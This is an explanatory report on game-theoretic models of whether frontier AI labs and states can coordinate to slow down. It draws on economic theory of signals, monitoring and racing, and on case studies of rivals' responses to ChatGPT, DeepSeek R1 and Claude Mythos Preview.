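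An AI lab's decision to delay a powerful model could be ambiguous in the same way. Rivals might conclude that the lab takes the dangers seriously, or that it is having trouble with the model and they should use the delay to get ahead. And if they expect a serious lab to pause for a year, they may ignore a pause of a few months.

### Whether public information can do harm

Morris and Shin had already given a more general warning in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, people want their choices to be close to the truth but also close to everyone else's. Each person sees one public signal and one private signal. Suppose the public signal has precision α and private signals have precision β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. If people put a weight w on matching others and 1 − w on being right, the public signal's share of the influence on their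 choices is

α/(α + (1 − w)β).

When the two signals are equally precise, the most accurate estimate gives each a share of 50%. But if w is 0.75, people give the public signal 80%, because it also helps them predict what others will do. Any error in the public signal therefore pushes everyone in the same direction. Morris and Shin proved that, as a result, making public information more precise can leave people further from the truth on average.

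Svensson (2006) accepted the mathematics but argued that the harmful case is very unlikely. In the model, more precise public information does harm only if w is above 0.5 and private information is at least eight times as precise as public information, which means that typical private errors are at most about 35% as large as the public one. Central banks spend heavily on research, so their information is unlikely to be that much less precise than everyone else's. Svensson also showed that people are always better off with the public signal than without it if it is at least as precise as the private ones.

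The model also assumes that society gains nothing when people match one another. In *Transparency of Information and Coordination in Economies with Investment Complementarities*, Angeletos and Pavan (2004) studied investments that are more productive when others invest too. They found that better public information helps when there is only one equilibrium, but that it can help people coordinate on a bad outcome as well as a good one when there are several.

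For AI labs, Svensson's argument seems stronger. Labs know a lot about their own models but much less about their rivals' plans, so public information about those plans is unlikely to be only one-eighth as precise as what they already have. The danger of a run is closer to the one Angeletos and Pavan described, in which an accurate announcement makes it easier to coordinate on a bad outcome.

### What separated the successes from the failure

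The ECB and LTCM's creditors offered support that could cover the whole problem. The ECB set no limit on its bond purchases. For LTCM, $3.6 billion was enough because the creditors who provided it were also the ones most likely to run, and a disorderly collapse would have hurt them more once they owned 90% of the fund. Silicon Valley Bank hoped to raise $2.25 billion against about $166 billion of deposits, and its depositors had not committed to keep their money there.

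Large players can fail in this way too. On 16 March 2023, eleven big American banks publicly deposited $30 billion with First Republic, which was also suffering a run. Its customers withdrew over $100 billion that quarter, and regulators closed it on 1 May. By contrast, the US government guaranteed all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits two days after it failed, so its customers had no reason to race one another to withdraw their money.

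Silicon Valley Bank also announced its plan before it had the money. The investment firm General Atlantic had agreed to buy $500 million of shares, but only if the wider share sale went through, so the bank would lose that investment too if the sale failed, when it would need the money most. LTCM's creditors announced the rescue after they had all agreed to pay. Draghi spoke before OMT existed, but the ECB did not need anyone else's money to carry it out.

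Finally, the two successful defences revealed little bad news. Investors had known about Spain's troubles for months, and LTCM had told its own investors about its losses three weeks before the rescue. People mainly learned that help was coming. Silicon Valley Bank's customers, however, learned about the problem and the proposed solution at the same time and could act on the problem immediately.

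No AI lab can guarantee an industry-wide slowdown the way the ECB could guarantee a bond market. A leading lab that wants to calm a race would therefore do better to agree terms with its main rivals before announcing anything, or to announce a step it has already taken and can sustain alone. A pledge that takes effect only once others join would reassure rivals as little as General Atlantic's promise reassured depositors.

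## Whether slowing down is a coordination problem for AI labs

The comparison with currency attacks and bank runs holds only if a lab would rather slow down than race when its rivals slow down. A lab that free-rides by racing while the others slow down may gain both a safer world and a bigger lead. If so, a leading lab's signal cannot start a slowdown, because a rival that fully believed it would still do better by racing.

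Economists and philosophers published several models of this problem in 2026. In most of them, whether labs face a coordination problem depends on how dangerous the race is and how quickly rivals can see each other's actions.

### What a lab gains by racing alone

A lab can free-ride only if other labs' restraint makes that lab safer. Suppose five labs each add a fifth of the danger. If four of them slow down, the fifth gets most of the extra safety while pulling ahead. But suppose the danger depends only on the most capable model in existence. A lab that races alone will soon have that model, so it gains ground on its rivals but removes the safety their restraint would have provided.

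*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and each add to a shared risk of catastrophe. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power each lab uses for capability research would stretch the race to 69 months and cut that chance to about 4%.

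Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risks. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower this total by 0.083. Labs acting as one would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.0025, which is enough to make up for getting the prize a month later. A lab acting alone bears only a third of the harm its speed causes, so it would need three times that reduction, or 0.0075. That is still far below 0.083, so the rest of the motive to race must come from the contest for the prize. Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce racing at this speed, so the model shows how much an earlier finish would have to improve a lab's chance of winning, not how much it does.

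When one lab in this model adopts the cautious pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan adds that with other kinds of prize, they might not slow down in response at all. A leader's example can therefore have some effect, but it falls far short of producing a joint slowdown. Removing the advantage of finishing earlier works much better. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace on their own. Real labs, however, publish late and keep much of their research private.

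### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger depends on the most capable model. Two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), which they can change at any time. Safety research raises a threshold, the highest capability that carries no danger, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as that firm moves further above it. Firms face no risk if they both stay exactly on the threshold by moving at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

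Each firm's profits grow at a rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at a smaller rate β when its rival's does. Profits therefore grow at α − β if both firms race and at g(α − β) if both pace.

A stream of profits that starts at 1, grows at a rate k and loses value at a discount rate r is worth 1/(r − k). Joint pacing from the threshold is therefore worth

P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

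The risk of disaster acts like extra discounting. The effective hazard, h, is the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing risk. Joint racing is then worth

R = 1/(r + h − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which means

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow from 1 to g. Joint pacing is worthwhile if it removes at least that much risk. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1 a year, the effective hazard must be at least 0.05, or about 5% a year. If safety research advanced at 0.9 instead, an effective hazard of 1% a year would be enough.

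This condition compares two joint outcomes, so it doesn't show when a race will end. If a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens, slowing from 1 to g reduces the leader's profit growth by (1 − g)α. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally either way, so β makes no difference. The leader therefore slows alone only if h is above (1 − g)α, which is 15% a year when α is 0.3 and g is 0.5.

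| Effective hazard (g = 0.5, α = 0.3, β = 0.2) | Which behaviour can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| 5% to 15% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15% a year | Only pacing |

Below 5%, the firms would choose to race together even if they could sign a perfectly enforceable agreement to pace, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would prefer joint restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has similar payoffs before any disaster risk builds up. Two unsafe developers earn 2 each in a round and two safe ones earn 1 each, so restraint becomes attractive only once the risk over the whole race is high enough. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, while a disaster could harm everyone. A government might therefore want a slowdown at a level of risk the firms would accept.

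Between 5% and 15%, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each may race because it expects the other to. At 10%, with a discount rate of 12%, joint pacing is worth about 14 years of current profits and joint racing about 8. A signal could lead both firms to pace in this range. The range has width (1 − g)β, so it would disappear if firms lost nothing from a rival's progress.

Pacing can last whenever it is better for both firms. The possibility of cheating doesn't prevent it, because the firms see each other's capabilities continuously. A firm that speeds up gains only a momentary lead before its rival speeds up too, so it has to choose between pacing together and racing together. It doesn't have the option that tempts players in a prisoner's dilemma, which here would be racing while its rival stays slow.

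### Why the leader waits for the follower

When one firm is ahead in the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, and the leader slows down or pauses to let it. The follower's racing adds no danger while it is behind, because danger depends only on the most capable model. Racing also raises the follower's profits and closes the gap sooner, so the leader loses less by waiting. The leader gives up its lead in exchange for safe growth afterwards.

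Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader starts on the threshold with a small lead. Racing immediately is worth 0.345 to the leader, in units of its initial yearly profit. If it instead slows until the follower catches up, it gets 0.340 if the follower keeps racing and, under the same assumptions, about 0.370 if the follower paces alongside it. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the follower is at least 17% likely to pace once the two are level.

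That is much less than the two-thirds confidence needed in the earlier stag hunt between labs, because the leader has only a small lead to lose and can resume racing as soon as the follower lets it down. It also means the follower's signals matter. A leader that already wants to slow down may learn more from a rival's credible promise to stop racing once it catches up than the rival learns from anything the leader announces.

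If safety research is far behind, the leading lab keeps racing because a pause would sacrifice too much growth while existing models remained dangerous. In some cases, it races for a while to increase its profits before pausing.

### Why hidden progress makes slowing harder

AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk only after a fixed lag of L years. A firm that secretly races can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival may start racing too, but it is already behind.

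In the example above, a cheating lab's profits grow at α − gβ, or 20% a year, until its rival notices, compared with 5% a year if both labs pace. How tempting that is depends on how dangerous racing is. If the risk above the threshold is a constant 10% a year and the discount rate is 12%, the labs can sustain pacing as long as each would notice the other cheating within about 7.7 years. If the risk is 6%, the limit falls to about 1.4 years. If profits, risks and discounting all moved ten times as fast, those limits would shrink to about nine months and seven weeks. Labs that only slightly prefer pacing therefore need to see each other's progress quickly to sustain it.

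Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the lag by letting an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access much like an employee's, track their internal research. They name METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Rivals would learn more from this than from a pledge, because they would also see if the lab started racing again.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), reached a less simple conclusion about transparency. In its model, two firms race, and a firm that stops can never restart. As capability rises, the firms reach a level at which each would rather stop than continue, even if its rival had already stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race never goes beyond that level, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

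If firms learn about a stop only after a delay, each would like to stop second. It can then keep its position until it is sure that the rival has stopped. When the delay is long, a race that ends in certain disaster can become an equilibrium. Trust also matters, because each firm may suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. If the environment is one in which the firms would both prefer to stop immediately, the outcome depends on how much they trust each other:

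- With little trust, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster.
- With a moderate amount, they may stop immediately or race until disaster.
- With a lot, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

A leader's signal that raises trust from low to moderate would therefore make a joint stop possible without ensuring it. At moderate trust, faster detection can do harm at first, because it reduces what a lab loses by waiting for its rival to stop. This can undo an equilibrium in which both stop at once. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

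Role-playing exercises suggest that people find this kind of trust difficult. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games in which players acted as governments and AI companies. The three main facilitators recalled that even when players agreed to slow progress and focus on safety, trust was hard to establish and deception was common. These are impressions, not measurements, but they are consistent with the problem of hidden progress in the model.

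### When knowing a rival's strength raises the risk

Older models of technology races gave a reason to keep capabilities secret. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

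When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader will be careful only if it is well ahead. If its lead is Δ and the enmity between teams is e, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team no longer gains by cutting corners to overtake it. A lead of 0.1 with enmity of 1 produces a safety level of only 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster.

The table applies the formulas to two teams. A higher μ means that capability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

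| Chance of disaster with two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, capability matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, capability matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but labs can hardly avoid knowing what their own models can do. The practical choice is therefore between the last two columns, and which is safer depends on how capable the teams are. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams also take large risks if they are close together. But if one team is far ahead, both teams know it, and neither has much reason to cut corners on safety.

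*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model, so the stronger competitor doesn't always win. It finds that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is very decisive, meaning a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. In its main example, public knowledge becomes more dangerous once a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, even close competitors gain little by cutting corners, so public knowledge is safer.

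Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik to illustrate the danger of a close public race. Before the Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, the United States had underestimated Soviet progress and not treated its own programme as urgent. After the launch, President Eisenhower made the programme a priority, and the first American satellite followed within four months. The missile race shows that an unproven boast can also provoke a rival. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had built 40 long-range missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't show how often such reactions occur.

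A laggard's response also depends on how hostile the rivalry is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

These results seem to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency because the models differ in what competitors can do with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it cannot reward a rival's restraint or respond when the rival speeds up. Knowing that a rival is close can therefore only change how tempted a team is to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other throughout and can adjust their speed, so the same information also lets them sustain a slowdown.

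For AI labs, this suggests that displaying capability and proving a slower pace could have opposite effects. In late 2026 the leading labs were only a few months apart. If small leads were decisive, revealing each lab's strength would be most dangerous when the labs were that close. An embedded evaluator might reduce the danger by confirming whether a lab had kept to an agreed pace without publishing everything its models could do. Rivals could still estimate a lab's current capability from its last release and its confirmed pace.

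### Rivals outside the slowdown

If the leading labs slowed together, they would still have to compete with anyone who had not joined them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem with a leading country and a follower six months behind. The race covers the same stages of AI development as Gan's model of competing labs, and the leader again takes 18 months to finish at full speed. Many of the assumptions come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results are illustrations rather than predictions.

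Two policies in this model lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the chance of one happening anywhere if the follower keeps racing. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's chance from 75% to 65% but raises the overall chance from 80% to 97%. Requiring the leader's researchers to use AI models from some months earlier lowers the leader's chance to 68% but raises the overall chance to 87%. Both policies slow the leader late in the race, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower catches up and the two countries spend longer developing highly dangerous systems at the same time.

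A leader's restraint doesn't always backfire in this way. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe anywhere while the follower races. It also shows how much the result depends on whether the danger ends when the first country finishes, for example because that country can then use its AI to protect everyone.

| Leader's policy | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
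|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months and do more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pause for 12 months and use all computing power for customers | 71% | 96% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Older models for research | 87% | 97% |

An early pause does much more good than a late slowdown if the leader uses the time for safety research. The leader can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes, even though the follower starts only six months behind. The follower slows as it catches up, because about four fifths of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader and there is less left to learn as the gap closes. But if the follower's AI remains dangerous after the leader finishes, a pause by the leader alone barely helps.

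### How monitoring can turn a dilemma into a coordination game

Gan also considered an agreement under which both countries pause. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. If one advances while the other pauses, the one that advances gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both advance.

Monitoring changes the game if the honest country can discover a secret advance in time and resume development itself, leaving both countries with 1.0. If the chance of discovery in time is p, a secret advance is worth 3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p on average. When p is at least about 0.32, this is no more than the 2.5 each country gets if both pause, so pausing becomes the best response to a rival that pauses. Both advancing is still an equilibrium too, so the dilemma has become a coordination game. A signal of good faith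 could now matter, which it could not without monitoring.

Monitoring has to become more intensive over time because both countries keep installing chips during a pause, so a cheat could develop faster later on. The follower would need 12 months to catch the paused leader at the start, 8.6 months after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. If the follower also agrees to do as much safety research as the leader, the agreement can last about 25 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32 months.

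These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the shrinking response time is a more general problem, especially for closely matched rivals. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months. At the original cost of monitoring, the two could not sustain an agreement even at the start. Frontier labs are similarly close, so a joint pause would probably need fast, cheap monitoring from the first day.

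### When states would choose a moratorium

Even without monitoring, fear of losing control of AI could give governments enough reason to stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that must each decide whether to race to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses to maximise safety avoids this risk from its own AI but is less likely to win. C is the harm from losing control, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

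The decision depends on q, the chance that the rival would win if both states made the same choice. Suppose that winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth nothing, and that a small advantage in capability has a large effect on who wins. With the values Roussel and colleagues use for this case, a state will join a rival's pause if

C ≥ 5.18q − 1,

and will pause even while its rival races if

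C ≥ 19.73q − 1.

The table applies these conditions to two equal states, and to a leader with an 88% chance of winning.

| State | Joins a rival's pause if C is at least | Pauses alone if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance | 0 | 1.4 |
| Laggard with a 12% chance | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two equal states both race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if C is above 8.9. Between those values, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust", and it is the only one of their four situations in which a signal could determine whether the states race or pause.

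When one state has a large lead, there is no range of C in which trust matters. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses regardless, and the laggard races because racing gives it the best chance of winning. Above 3.6, the laggard pauses too, but only because it fears losing control. Under these assumptions, the range disappears once the leader's chance of winning exceeds about 79%. A dominant leader can therefore find it easy to pause and still have no influence over a laggard that is willing to risk losing control.

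Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite opinion polls, open letters signed by researchers, and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government values safety enough to give up a chance of winning. Two of the seven authors were affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper's model allows each state only one choice, so a state cannot pause briefly to see whether the other side follows.

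### When a leading lab's signal can matter

A leading lab's signal can bring about a slowdown if its rivals already think the race is dangerous enough to justify slowing down together, but not dangerous enough for the leader to slow down alone. Several lab leaders have said they would slow down if others did, which would put their companies in that range if they meant it. But labs disagree about the danger. In the example with cutoffs of 5% and 15%, a lab that puts the risk at 10% a year would want to slow down together, while one that puts it at 3% would rather race. Convincing evidence that the risk was higher might change the second lab's mind, but proof of the first lab's good faith would not.

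For rivals that do want a joint slowdown, the signal must also show whether the leader is keeping to its slower pace, early enough for them to respond if it isn't. A statement alone does neither, but a pause under outside monitoring could do both, especially if the leader is only slightly ahead and can resume quickly if the others don't follow.

The labs that might join must also together produce enough of the danger. If a developer outside the group is close behind and keeps racing, the group can use an early pause to make its own models safer but can't wait indefinitely for that developer to join.

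## Capability releases and rivals' responses: ChatGPT, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Mythos Preview

When a lab reveals a new capability, its rivals learn what is possible, how far behind they are and what customers want. They may speed up as a result, even if the lab promises to handle the capability carefully. OpenAI's ChatGPT, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview all drew quick and very public responses. But some rivals may have been about to act anyway, so their existing plans matter as much as the speed of their reactions when judging a release's effect.

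### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and a million people signed up within five days. Google learned little about the technology from the release, since it had shown its own conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 and was already testing it with small groups of users. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told employees in December 2022 that Google had similar models but moved "more conservatively than a small startup" because wrong answers could damage its reputation.

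ChatGPT's release mainly showed that millions of people would use a chatbot that often made mistakes. Everyone could see this, so Google knew that its investors and competitors had seen it too.

On 21 December, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected several teams to work on AI. A month later, the newspaper described an internal presentation with plans for more than 20 new products in 2023. The presentation also proposed a "green lane" to speed up fairness reviews and said that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. This is unusually direct evidence that one lab's release led another to become less cautious.

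Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. The next day, Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge, referring to Google, that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Bard's first advertisement contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

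Bard opened to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bloomberg later reported that an employee who tested it had called it "a pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found it wasn't ready. The manager replied that senior leaders had made the final decision and approved only a limited, experimental launch.

Google would probably have released a chatbot without ChatGPT, but later. At a conference in October 2025, Pichai estimated the difference at a few months and said Google's version had still had too many problems. He was speaking with hindsight about his own company, but the work on LaMDA supports his account. Microsoft was even less dependent on ChatGPT's release, because the new Bing ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022.

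ChatGPT also ended a less public case of restraint. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic disclosed that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Rivals could hardly have followed this example, because Anthropic had not told them about it at the time. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

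Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI considered whether the launch would push other developers to speed up. According to its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), forecasters predicted that a further six-month delay and a quieter launch would each reduce that pressure. But the card added that recent releases had shown that a quiet launch has a limited effect when people can easily try a new capability for themselves.

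### DeepSeek R1 and the value of information alone

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund, was much smaller than the leading American labs. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, the first prominent model of this kind, on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and published a paper on how it trained the model. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $60 for o1.

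DeepSeek had trained the underlying model, V3, on 2,048 Nvidia chips. It estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any American company to that point. The $5.6 million figure had been public since December and R1 had been available for a week, but more people were now paying attention. DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart, so investors knew that other investors were looking at the same facts. This resembles the publicity multiplier that Morris and Shin described. Nvidia's shares regained most of the loss within about a month.

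OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive that day and promised to "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, on 31 January. But Altman had announced on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks, so R1 had little or no effect on its timing.

R1 had a clearer effect on how OpenAI offered its models. Altman credited R1 with OpenAI's decision to show users more of its models' reasoning, which the company started doing in early February. He said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open models. In August 2025, OpenAI released language models that anyone could download, its first since GPT-2 in 2019.

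Spending on chips rose, although many investors had expected cheap training to reduce it. Four days after R1's release, Meta announced that it would invest $60–65 billion in 2025. In February, Google's parent company announced a plan to spend about $75 billion, up from about $53 billion in 2024. Companies prepare such budgets over months, so R1 probably didn't cause these increases. But it didn't prevent them either, even though it seemed to show that a lab could manage with less.

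The leading labs also had less to learn from R1's methods than smaller developers did. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the main ideas behind o1, and Google had released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the industry's existing downward trend, and that its models performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older. He concluded that the United States should tighten its limits on chip exports to China, a policy he already supported.

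President Donald Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American companies to concentrate on winning. Several American states and government bodies banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. In April 2025, the US government restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules, but it allowed them again that summer. Officials under the previous president had reportedly considered this restriction, so R1 may have only strengthened an existing case for it.

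A small developer can therefore influence a whole field by revealing information. This fits Corsetti and colleagues' result that a well-informed first mover can persuade others to follow regardless of its size. But R1 gave nobody a reason to slow down. It showed that a Chinese lab could come close to the leaders at low cost, which increased the number of developers a slowdown would need to include.

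### What Anthropic revealed and what it withheld

Anthropic revealed a capability and announced restraint on the same day, 7 April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

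Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that maintained important software, so that they could find and fix flaws. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

Rivals could check Anthropic's description against a British government evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company's network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the test could not show whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

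It is harder to judge how much Anthropic gave up by limiting access. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned to release this version to everyone. Participants would also pay for the model once they had used up their free allowance. Rivals could see the limited release as a sacrifice for safety, the launch of an expensive product for large customers, or both.

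Just Security noted that at least one group gained unauthorised access despite the limits, through one of Anthropic's vendors, and argued that restricting the model could only buy time.

### How OpenAI and Google responded

OpenAI had started restricting access to some of its cyber tools two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On 5 February, OpenAI launched a programme that checked users' identities before letting them use its models for riskier security work (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Researchers who needed less restricted models could apply for an invitation. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was finalising a model similar to Mythos Preview for a small set of companies in this programme.

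OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users a week after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. It probably didn't plan and build this response in seven days. But it may have had more than a week's warning, because the press had reported on Mythos's abilities before the announcement.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also rejected the idea that a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its programme, whereas Anthropic had given access to only about 50 organisations. OpenAI still shared Anthropic's view that the most permissive models should go only to vetted users, and only those in its programme's highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber.

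On 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released its new general model, GPT-5.5, to paying customers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the model had "High" cyber capability, one level below "Critical" on the company's own scale, and came with stricter filters against misuse. On 7 May, OpenAI released a less restricted version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source familiar with the model who described it as roughly on a par with Mythos.

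OpenAI had almost certainly developed these abilities independently. Nearly 200 partners had tried GPT-5.5 before its release, so OpenAI had little time to build it in response to Mythos. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, had already scored 79.0% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Axios reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 83.1% of the time on this kind of task.

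In British government tests, GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 successes for GPT-5.5 and 6 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. Before these models, the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Both models exceeded that trend, which suggests the two labs were making similar progress at the same time.

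Anthropic had expected its lead to last longer. Graham had estimated that other companies would need 6 to 18 months to release comparable models, but in early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) pointed out that defenders were losing their promised head start much sooner. The head start still helped defenders. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, although getting them fixed was now harder than finding them.

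Google's response changed over time. In the spring, Francis deSouza, its cloud division's operations chief, said customers "shouldn't expect to see a cyber version" of its Gemini model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*. Google was also one of Anthropic's partners and offered Mythos Preview to selected cloud customers, so it could profit from the model without copying it.

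At its developer conference, however, Google invited selected experts to try CodeMender, which it had introduced the previous October to find and fix flaws. In *Google wants to compete with Anthropic’s Mythos*, Field (2026) reported that Pichai credited Mythos with showing that very large models were valuable for security, and added, "it's something we are capable of doing as well." Google did later launch a specialised model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which OODA Loop's *Google launches a cheaper alternative to large AI security models like Mythos* reported would go first to governments and trusted partners.

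Mythos seems to have influenced Google more than OpenAI, since Google reversed a public position. But Pichai explained the reversal by citing the value of such models, not the need to limit access to them. Google limited access too, perhaps because it saw the same risks or because it most wanted governments and large companies as customers.

### Anthropic moves toward wider access

Anthropic soon moved closer to OpenAI's approach. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic also said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of such capabilities and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

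About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model in the same class as Mythos, with safeguards that blocked or limited risky uses. It reserved the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) noted that OpenAI already used a similar two-tier system. Anthropic said its new safeguards were much more effective than any previous ones, but its earlier statement had suggested a longer wait.

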